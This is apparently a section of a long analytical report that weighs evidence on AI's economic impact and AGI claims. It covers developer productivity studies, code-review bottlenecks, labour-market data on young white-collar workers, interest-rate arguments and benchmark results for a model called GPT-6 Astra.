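Each of these results applies to a particular model and kind of work at a past date. The early 2025 trial was good evidence that Claude 3.7 could not do a senior programmer's job but, like other experience with older models, it has almost no bearing on Brockman's claim about Astra. The change in results from one experiment to the next is more relevant to claims about the pace of progress. It suggests rapid improvement, but the second trial is too unreliable to measure how rapid.

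### A company that told its programmers to double their output

Field studies avoid the problem of refusals by observing people in their normal jobs. But they lack random assignment, so researchers need another way to separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. It did not limit the use of AI tools.

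The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, 2.09 times the early 2025 average of 21.2 a month. But that increase also includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company in the meantime. The study therefore compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose use of AI hadn't changed. By this estimate, output rose to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at the same time. Better models or automated reviewers may have caused some of it, so the full effect of AI lies between 1.5 and 2.09 times.

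The developers apparently didn't game the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of new features and bug fixes rose faster than the total number of pull requests. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

The gain varied widely by project and by user. Starting to use AI raised output by 44% in projects the company had begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain could be due to chance. METR's first trial, which found a slowdown, also took place in old and complicated projects. The heaviest users tripled their output within nine months while the lightest users gained nothing, although people who were already becoming more productive may have used AI more.

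The number of pull requests across the company roughly tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which is reassuring, but that measure reflects only mistakes noticed fairly soon.

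He and colleagues regard the company as close to an ideal setting for AI and treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry at that time. Pull requests are also an intermediate product that customers don't buy.

### From code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) examined later stages of the work, closer to when it reaches the customer. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing code, and distinguished three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that complete a task on their own. Many developers who appear not to use AI may be using it privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

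The table shows output after developers adopted all three generations of tools, as a multiple of what it would have been without them. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a finished version that people can install.

| Measure of output | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

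Someone could honestly describe these developers as 17 times as productive, 180% more productive or 30% more productive, depending on the row they cite. The number of releases is the closest measure of what users get, but it could understate progress if each release now contains more.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces for apps and browser extensions. The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, sharply in Apple's App Store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any of the four, and a growing share of them have almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have had time to discover them, and it isn't possible to tell which from the data. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where a useful program might have only a dozen users.

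### How a bottleneck shrinks the gain

Releasing software takes several steps, and AI has sped up some of them much more than others. If a team can write 30 changes a day but review only 12, it will release 12, and writing code faster will only lengthen the queue for review.

Demirer and colleagues describe this with a measure called the elasticity of substitution, which is higher the more easily one input can replace another. They estimate it at 0.25 between the output of one stage, such as AI-written code, and the human effort needed at the next. This is low, so extra code is a poor substitute for people's time. For a single stage in which both inputs matter equally (a simplification for this example), the formula is:

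output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of incoming code and H is human effort, and both start at 1. If H stays at 1, doubling A raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by 2.8, as in the table, raises output by 24%, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%. Doubling both inputs would double the output.

The same pattern appears inside firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records from 718 companies, including code, task lists and calendars, and found that AI agents make programmers more productive at coding but that the gains don't fully carry through to software output. Reviews take longer, and reviewers comment more and send back a larger share of changes. AI companies face the same problem when they measure their own productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that an eightfold rise in the amount of code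 at Anthropic doesn't mean an eightfold rise in research.

People review AI's code largely because they can't rely on it, so the bottleneck and the small rise in releases are evidence about the models as well as the organisation. An AI that wrote dependable code and accurately flagged the parts it might have got wrong would need much less checking, and H would stop holding output back. By this reasoning, a 30% rise in releases counts against the claim that the tools of 2022 to early 2026 could replace a whole software team, but it is weak evidence of how long the bottleneck will last. The company that He and colleagues studied moved most of its reviewing to AI within months, and if the quality of its code holds up, others will probably follow.

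### Giving AI the whole job

Another approach is to have AI do the work alone and judge only the result. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents whole freelance projects, such as an animation or an architectural drawing, with the client's brief and files. Human evaluators then decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result. At launch, the best agent succeeded in 2.5% of projects. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) still put AI's failure rate on remote freelance projects above 95%.

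GDPval, which OpenAI published in September 2025, produced much higher scores. It consists of tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. They rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at launch, as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of cases. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83% for GPT-5.4.

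These scores are compatible because the tests measure different things. A GDPval task comes with the material the worker needs and usually produces a document or spreadsheet, the formats models handle best. Many freelance projects take longer and require the agent to notice that a video stutters or that two drawings of the same house don't match. The standards also differ. A win rate doesn't measure how bad a model's failures are, so a model can win most comparisons with experts and still occasionally fail too badly to be used without supervision.

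The 83% doesn't prove that GPT-5.4 met the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because somebody had already divided each job into self-contained tasks and gathered the files, and deciding what needs doing is a large part of many jobs. The freelance result could understate an AI's abilities in other kinds of work. Remote freelancing includes a great deal of design, audio and video, so an AI could fail at most of it and still be excellent at accounting. Both sets of scores predate Astra.

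Li, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) of the MIT FutureTech team collected more than 17,000 evaluations of AI's work on over 3,000 tasks from people who do those tasks in their jobs. They found that AI performed well and was improving steadily in many kinds of work at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. But they included only tasks that a model can do in text, so we can learn little from their results about jobs where AI struggles with files, images or equipment.

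A model's measured success rate on the same task depends on how the work is judged. METR showed code that had passed automatic tests to the maintainers of the projects it was written for, and they would have rejected about half of it. At that rate, maintainers would accept only about 40% of the code from a model that scores 80% on a coding benchmark. Becker and colleagues had observed part of the reason in 2025, when agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main function of a change right but left out documentation and important tests, or broke the project's style rules.

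Rejected code may still be useful, because the maintainer might need only a few minutes to fix it. Maintainers also reject plenty of code written by people, so the acceptance rate for AI code should be compared with the rate for human code rather than with 100%. But someone has to make the fixes, and this is one way that AI with impressive benchmark results can still leave people with a backlog of code to review.

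### What usage records show

AI companies can study millions of real conversations, far more than any experiment could cover. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, estimated in January 2026 how often the model succeeds at tasks of different lengths. In work that firms sent to Claude through their own software, its success rate fell to 50% at tasks that would take a person about 3.5 hours. In conversations on Claude's website and app, the rate fell to 50% at tasks of about 19 hours. Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded.

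Both figures come from the same family of models, so most of the gap probably comes from how people use the models. In a conversation, a user can break a long job into steps and correct each one before starting the next. The 19-hour figure therefore describes a person and a model working together, and is not comparable with a test in which the model works alone.

Users also choose which tasks to give Claude, mostly ones they expect it to manage, so the records omit the tasks they kept for themselves. The success rate therefore overestimates how well Claude would do on work in general. It may also stay the same when the model improves, if users respond by giving it harder tasks.

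The choice of tasks also distorts estimates of time saved. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who splits an eight-hour day equally between documents and pull requests, spending an hour on each one and finishing four of each. If AI halves the time for a pull request and the engineer still splits the day equally, they finish four documents and eight pull requests.

- The old day's work took 8 hours and would now take 6, a gain of 33% (8 ÷ 6).
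- The new day's work takes 8 hours and would once have taken 12, a gain of 50% (12 ÷ 8).

Under METR's simplifying assumptions, the true gain in the value of the engineer's work lies between these two. The range widens quickly as AI gets better at one task. If pull requests once took five hours and now take one, the gain is 67% on the old work, 200% on the new work and 124% in value, given METR's assumption about how much the engineer values each.

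Usage records contain only the new work, so they tend to give the highest of these figures. METR calls the extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", jobs that people take on only because AI has made them quick. Someone who would never have spent three days building a chart of their expenses may let an AI build one in ten minutes. Based on the records, the saving is three days, but the chart was worth only ten minutes of the person's time.

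METR applies this criticism to an estimate by the Anthropic researchers Tamkin and McCrory. They found that people use Claude for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%. From this they calculated an economy-wide productivity gain of around 17%. But the 80% comes from the requests that people chose to send to Claude. A translator might send it only the routine paragraphs, and the time saved on all translation would then be much smaller.

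METR (2026) found similar problems when it analysed 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code in January 2026. Another AI model estimated how long the work would have taken by hand. Across the seven people, the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times as long, and the person at the top of the range was running more than two agents at once on average. METR treats these numbers as soft upper limits. Several of the staff also estimated their own savings, and all of them gave lower figures than the AI did. And a person who is four times as fast at coding but spends half the day in meetings gets only 2.5 times as much done in total.

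### Why personal impressions err in both directions

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The typical respondent thought AI made them three times as fast and made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable. METR's first trial was under way that month, and the experienced programmers in it were 19% slower with AI and didn't notice. METR's own employees reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey, which may have been because they knew the result of that trial.

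The survey covered different people doing different work, so many of them may have been right. But METR checked the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see the published work of two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

People can easily mistake less effort for less time. Writing code by hand feels like work throughout, while waiting for an agent feels like a break, even if both take the same time. People also remember the afternoon when AI did a week's work and forget the smaller delays, or they count a task they wouldn't have done without AI as saving all the time it would have taken by hand. Expertise doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes, since the economists and machine-learning researchers who predicted the trial's result were further off than the programmers.

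Other mistakes make AI look worse than it is. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a light user and a heavy user of the same tools could have given opposite accounts, each accurate about their own experience. The light user would be wrong only in concluding that the tools were useless. Someone who gave up on AI in early 2025 may also underestimate it, because their memories, though accurate, are of models that companies have since replaced several times.

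Even a recent disappointment with AI is hard to interpret without knowing how long the task would have taken without it. The economist Halperin remembered spending three hours supervising an AI as it moved his playlists. He saved seven hours if the job would have taken ten by hand, but lost an hour if it would have taken two. He would probably have been equally annoyed in both cases.

A user who wants a better answer can copy METR's first design by listing some tasks, estimating how long each will take, flipping a coin for each to decide whether to use AI, and recording how long it takes. Even with 246 tasks, METR's interval was 37 percentage points wide, so one person with twenty tasks could detect only a very large effect. The user would also have to do about half of the tasks without AI, which many of METR's programmers refused to do even for $50 an hour.

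## Jobs, productivity and financial markets

National statistics cover millions of workers, so they can reveal much smaller effects of AI than one person's trial could. But governments can't randomly assign AI to half of the economy, so economists have to compare what happened with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Their answers depend heavily on that estimate.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

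The boldest claims about AI imply that economic growth will speed up. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the Yale economist William Nordhaus (2017) worked out which statistics should change if this were about to happen. He uses "singularity" to mean growth that keeps accelerating, and he dates its arrival to when the economy grows by more than 20% a year.

In his model, growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs to production, such as labour, energy and materials. If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, firms shift towards computing as it gets cheaper, and growth rises. If it is below 1, the scarce inputs limit output, and better computers eventually make hardly any difference. Demirer and colleagues found this kind of bottleneck in software.

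The arithmetic is simple:

growth of output = α × (growth of capital + improvement of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

Here α is, roughly, the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital. While α is well below 1, the slow growth of the workforce holds back economic growth. As α approaches 1, output depends almost entirely on machines, and the economy can use that output to build more machines, which produce still more output. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth was too fast to fit on his chart. Workers' share of income shrank but their wages soared, so falling pay is not one of his warning signs.

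Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise. The table gives its verdicts as of July 2026 beside the originals.

| Series | Movement that would point to a singularity | Nordhaus's result | Stanford's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure |
| Productivity growth | Rising | Negative | Neutral |
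| Capital's share of income | Rising | Positive, but a century away | Strong evidence |
| Capital compared with output | Rising ever faster | Negative | Dropped because the expected direction is unclear |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising | Positive, but over a century away | Mild or strong evidence, depending on the measure |
| Productivity growth that official accounts miss | Rising | Negative | Dropped for now for lack of data |

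The lab also tracks interest rates, energy use and a few other series. Six of its 12 indicators are neutral, four give mild evidence and two give strong evidence. The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

Even the two strong results are weaker evidence than they sound. The lab compares each series with a range of simulated outcomes centred on its 2010 trend level, and calls the evidence strong when the series reaches the top 5% of that range. A series that was already rising before 2010 and kept rising can therefore reach the top 5%. Both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing old upward trends.

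Nordhaus got his dates by extending such trends. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%. That share has risen by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000, and at that pace it would reach 80% around 2100. The method assumes that change will be gradual. If AI began to improve itself inside a laboratory next year, the statistics up to that moment could look the same as they do now. The tests are therefore good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed the economy, but only weak evidence about whether it will by 2030.

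### Output per hour

Most people would look for AI's effect in labour productivity, the value of output per hour worked. In February 2026 Erik Brynjolfsson, the economist who directs the Stanford lab, argued in the Financial Times that the productivity take-off was "finally visible". The government had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing at a healthy pace, so he reasoned that each hour of work must have produced more (Fortune, 2026). He estimated that productivity rose by 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the 1.4% average of the past decade.

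The official figure, released in March, was lower. Productivity in 2025 averaged 2.2% more than in 2024, and it grew at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also raised the third quarter's annual rate to 5.2%, and its average for the current business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. Growth in 2025 therefore looks exceptional compared with Brynjolfsson's ten-year average, but it matches the average for the current cycle, which began before the pandemic and before ChatGPT.

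Firms also probably didn't use AI enough in 2025 to explain much of a boom. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 5.7% in mid-2025. If AI made those hours a third more productive (a generous assumption for work that is mostly drafting and looking things up), the increase would have added about 0.5% to output. That would be a valuable gain, but data-centre construction, a change in the mix of industries or an ordinary data revision could produce one as large.

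Revisions make it hard to get a quick answer from productivity data. In March the Bureau lowered its count of hours worked for every quarter from the second of 2024 to the third of 2025 but left output unchanged. This raised measured productivity growth for work done up to two years earlier. By July, Brynjolfsson's own lab found no break in productivity growth from recent levels.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

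An effect too small to show in national totals could still be large for particular workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen looked for such an effect in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), using records from the American payroll company ADP that cover between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. They divided occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do, and compared workers of the same age in more and less exposed jobs.

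Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier. It opened because firms hired fewer young people, since departures from exposed jobs did not rise. Older workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

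Interest rates are the obvious alternative explanation for the gap, because they rose steeply in 2022, just before it appeared. The researchers adjusted for an estimate of how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and also for education and remote work. The table compares young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with those in the least exposed.

| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, in percentage points | Standard error |
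|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether people can do the job remotely | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, degrees and working from home together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the results. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers point out that the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. The adjustment for remote work is also relevant to trade, because firms can often move jobs abroad if people can do them from home.

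Adjusting for education matters much more, halving the gap. With all three adjustments, the 95% interval runs from about −19 points to +3, so a gap of zero can no longer be ruled out. The table can't be used to decide between two possible explanations. Something other than AI may have hurt the market for young graduates, or AI may have hurt it because it does the kind of work that colleges teach, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect.

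To test whether earlier overhiring explained the pattern, the researchers left out technology firms and computer jobs, and the pattern remained. They also compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removed the effect of anything that hit a firm's whole staff, such as a tariff or the end of a hiring boom. In that comparison, the decline is significant only from 2024. An effect of AI is more plausible then than at the start of 2023, when few employers had done anything with ChatGPT. The later date also means that other causes probably explain some of the earlier decline.

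Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have measured AI's effect on employment. They acknowledge that employment in more and less exposed jobs had diverged at times before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Their most persuasive evidence that AI is a cause comes from records of how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand tasks to the model, but not in those where they mostly work alongside it. Interest rates are unlikely to explain that difference.

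### Danish firms with and without chatbots

A more direct approach is to find out which employers use AI. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared adopters with non-adopters before and after chatbots arrived. Both groups faced the same interest rates and any slump or change in trade that hit a whole occupation, so the effects of these should largely cancel out.

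The average effect of chatbots on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. This held even for people who used chatbots daily or reported large productivity gains. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that fewer young people were working in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but firms that had adopted chatbots contributed no more to this decline than firms that had not.

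This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the decline in young people's jobs, though it has gaps. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is between more use and less use. An employer that hasn't adopted AI may also stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, and a firm that loses business to a rival with better tools may cut jobs while its rival doesn't. The records end in December 2024, when the American decline within firms had only recently become noticeable and AI agents were at an early stage.

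In the same study, 85% of chatbot users said they used the time they saved to do other tasks at work, which would explain why neither their hours nor their employers' headcounts changed. AI can be useful to many people without affecting the statistics economists usually consult.

### The missing white-collar jobs

In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and the non-profit RAISE US published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. They estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if growth had continued on its 2005–19 path. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. As in the ADP data, the gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

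The estimate compares actual employment with what it would have been if the old trend had continued, so it depends heavily on which years set the trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* does a similar calculation for finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, but uses 2015–19 as the baseline and finds 3 million missing jobs. That period excludes the financial crisis, so its trend is steeper, at 1.9% a year. The two estimates cover somewhat different jobs, but the baseline alone could account for most of the difference between them. An extra half a percentage point of assumed growth each year, compounded from the end of 2019, adds more than a million jobs to projected employment in sectors of this size.

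Levanon argues, for three reasons, that the shortfall can't be a correction of earlier overhiring. The information industry, the one best known for overhiring, accounts for less than a tenth of the gap he measures. Total employment in the sectors he studied had only just returned to its trend by late 2022. And the gap has kept widening past the point when a correction should have ended. The third reason is a good one, but the second depends on his baseline. If the trend were slower, the same number of jobs in late 2022 would have been above it, which would suggest overhiring. The Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) had itself listed the correction of overhiring as a cause, along with streamlining and automation.

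The November estimate doesn't separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates or pandemic hiring, and its authors say that both may have contributed. Using a trend line doesn't remove the effects of trade or of moving office work abroad either. The 1.5 million figure is best read as the size of the decline that needs explaining. AI may account for a good part of it by now, but the decline began in April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT appeared, so AI is unlikely to have started it.

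None of the labour-market evidence resembles the effects a cheap, widely available AGI would have. Employers who could buy one would have little reason to replace only young, inexperienced workers, yet experienced workers in jobs exposed to AI have kept pace with everyone else. The evidence fits a technology that does some of the routine, checkable work once given to beginners and still needs an experienced person to supervise it.

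### What interest rates imply about AI

Data on jobs and productivity reflect only what AI has already done, but financial prices depend on what investors expect, so they could in principle move years before transformative AI arrives. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish based an argument on this, which they developed further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

People save because they expect to need the money later. Someone who is confident of being ten times richer in a decade has less reason to save and a good reason to borrow, and if most people feel this way, lenders can charge much more. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone also has little reason to save. Both expectations should therefore raise real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. In the simplest version of the theory:

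r = ρ + θ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1 and g is an ordinary 2%, then r is 3%.

Investors are never certain, so the next table shows how the rate changes with the probability they give to transformative AI. It uses the same invented values and supposes that AI either multiplies everyone's consumption by ten within ten years or leaves growth at 2%.

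| Probability of tenfold consumption | Real rate on a ten-year loan |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.9% |
| 25% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 24.0% |

The rate rises slowly at first because savings are most valuable in futures where people stay relatively poor, so savers prepare mainly for those. A 10% chance of extinction within the decade would likewise add only about one percentage point. Moderate interest rates are strong evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they are compatible with a 10% chance of it. They are also weak evidence about forecasts like Shane Legg's, which gives minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, because an investor could agree with Legg and still expect the economic effects to take decades.

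In their original essay, Chow and colleagues found that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. Rates now give sceptics less support. The Stanford tracker describes ten-year real rates as elevated, though still within their historical range, and counts them as mild evidence of transformation.

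But many other forces move interest rates. Governments with large deficits have to borrow, central banks change policy, and ageing populations save for retirement. The AI boom itself also raises the demand for loans. Wachter and Wachter report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and expected to invest roughly twice as much in 2026. Borrowing to fund investment on that scale could push rates up even if no household expected to become richer.

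### Bond yields around model releases

Looking at short periods around AI news reduces the influence of these other forces. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, examines US bond yields around major model releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect much faster growth. In the standard theory, the fall means investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought an extreme outcome, good or catastrophic, had become less likely.

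A fall in yields doesn't mean the models were weak. Prices react to the difference between news and expectations, so an excellent model can lower yields if traders had expected a better one. There were also few major releases in those two years, and over several weeks, news about inflation or the central bank could move yields more than a new model would.

Investors may not be paying attention to the possibility of superintelligence. A pension fund that buys 30-year bonds to match the pensions it owes doesn't need an opinion on it. In theory, better-informed investors would bet against such funds and correct the price, but they would have to borrow heavily and might take large losses for years before being proved right. An investor who expects extinction has even less reason to make the bet, because no one would survive to collect the winnings.

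The theory of saving is also open to question. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only meant more of the same goods, richer people would value an extra dollar less. But if AI led to treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might want to save as much as possible to afford them. Workers who expected to lose their jobs to AI would also save more. Both responses would push interest rates down, so rates could be low even if people firmly expected transformative AI.

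Technology companies' spending suggests that they expect an AI boom, whereas the bond market of 2023 did not suggest one. Wachter and Wachter argue that the five firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match their investment, so the investment reveals what they expect. The paper's model implies a boom that makes the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. The spending is better evidence of what the companies believe than a press briefing, because they lose the money if they are wrong. Still, these firms have a great deal to gain from AI, and their belief concerns their own sector more than the economy as a whole.

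### How soon each series could react

The table gives the shortest time in which each data series could show the effects of a true AGI if a company released one tomorrow at a price most firms could afford. These times are estimates based on how quickly the figures used here were published.

| Series | What a change could reveal | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Bond yields | Investors' beliefs about growth or catastrophe | None, if investors are paying attention |
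| Payroll records | Less hiring for exposed work | About two months after hiring changes |
| Official productivity | More output for each hour worked | About two months for a first estimate, up to two years for revisions |
| Surveys linked to official records, as in Denmark | Different outcomes for adopters and non-adopters | More than a year |
| Capital's share of income | A lasting shift of income from workers to owners of machines | Probably several years, to distinguish it from the old trend |

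Firms would also need time to change how they hire and organise work. This could take months if Patel is right about AI workers, or decades if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about diffusion. If the company kept the AGI for its own research instead, only the bond market could react early, and investors would first have to find out about the AGI.

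## Independent tests of the models

A test can reveal a new ability much sooner than payroll records or bond prices can, because it only requires someone to give the model a task and score the result. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the score that people shared was 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Astra also scored 62.7% on the same games.

### Two scores on the same games

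ARC-AGI-3 uses small, turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to try moves to see what they do, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Before launch, ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, not chosen for their skill at puzzles, and found that people can solve every game. Scores depend on both finishing and using few moves. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so that models can't memorise them.

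The two scores come from two versions of the harness, the software that shows the model the game and passes its moves back. The standard version discards Astra's reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it writes. The other version, an adapter for features that OpenAI built, also keeps Astra's earlier reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

This memory affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that this is 34 points higher than Astra's score at maximum effort in the standard harness.

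Both scores are legitimate. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare all companies' models under the same conditions, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. But the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking, so the adapter makes Astra's test conditions more like theirs. This makes the 99.9% score the better guide to what the model can do. A firm that builds a product on Astra without these memory features is using something closer to the version that scored 62.7%, so its complaints could be accurate.

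News reports, including TNW's, compared the 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the standard harness, so the fair comparison is 7.8% with 62.7%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July how much the same memory features helped Sol. Even so, progress was very fast. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models from earlier in 2026.

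ARC Prize had expected models to need many more moves than people even once they could solve the games, but Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level, on average, than the human baseline. Still, ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that full marks would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its definition of AGI covers every skill a human can acquire, so a test of one kind of skill can refute a claim of AGI but can't confirm it. An AGI would almost certainly do well, but so might a model that is just very good at small games, so a high score probably raises the odds that a model is an AGI only modestly.

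### Astra's other scores

Astra did much worse on several tests that look more like office work. The AGI Society collected these scores, most of which OpenAI had measured itself.

| Test | What it covers | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Operating a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs done by typing commands | 57.9% |
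| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Automating business processes | 41.4% |

These percentages don't measure how close Astra is to matching a person. The designers of each test decide how hard to make it, and an ordinary adult would score close to zero on FrontierMath. But a competent office worker can operate a computer, so the OSWorld result counts against a claim that Astra has the full range of human abilities. It counts much less against a claim that Astra meets the definition in OpenAI's charter.

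Tests based on paid work had similar results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave Astra a score of 65% on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that the newest models also fell short of what Epoch expects of an employee. Newer versions perform unevenly too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across 11 fields but called it bad at software engineering.

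### Seventy-five years of proposed tests

The AGI Society also assessed Astra against tests of general intelligence proposed long before Astra existed. The oldest is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. The Lovelace Test asks a machine to create something that its designers can't explain. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for both tests.

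Other proposals require a body, a lot of time or both. In the coffee test, named after Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to go into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the robot student test, it has to earn a university degree. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed testing whether a machine could do the jobs people are paid to do, which is close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. The society notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on several of the abilities these proposals cover.

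A missing result isn't a failure, so the comparison mostly shows that Huang and Brockman had too little evidence for their claims. It also shows why the achievements of different systems shouldn't be added together. Most definitions of AGI require one system to have all the abilities. Waymo's software drives cars and an internal OpenAI model proves theorems, but that isn't evidence that Astra can do either.

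### The ten tasks of Marcus and Brundage

*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet between Marcus and Brundage on ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. A panel of judges will decide the bet, so the verdicts below are provisional. "Untested" means the best-known benchmarks don't cover the task as Marcus worded it.

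| Task | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its plot, characters and jokes | Untested |
| Do the same for a new novel | Untested |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | Untested |
| Learn a new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Close to met |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Untested |
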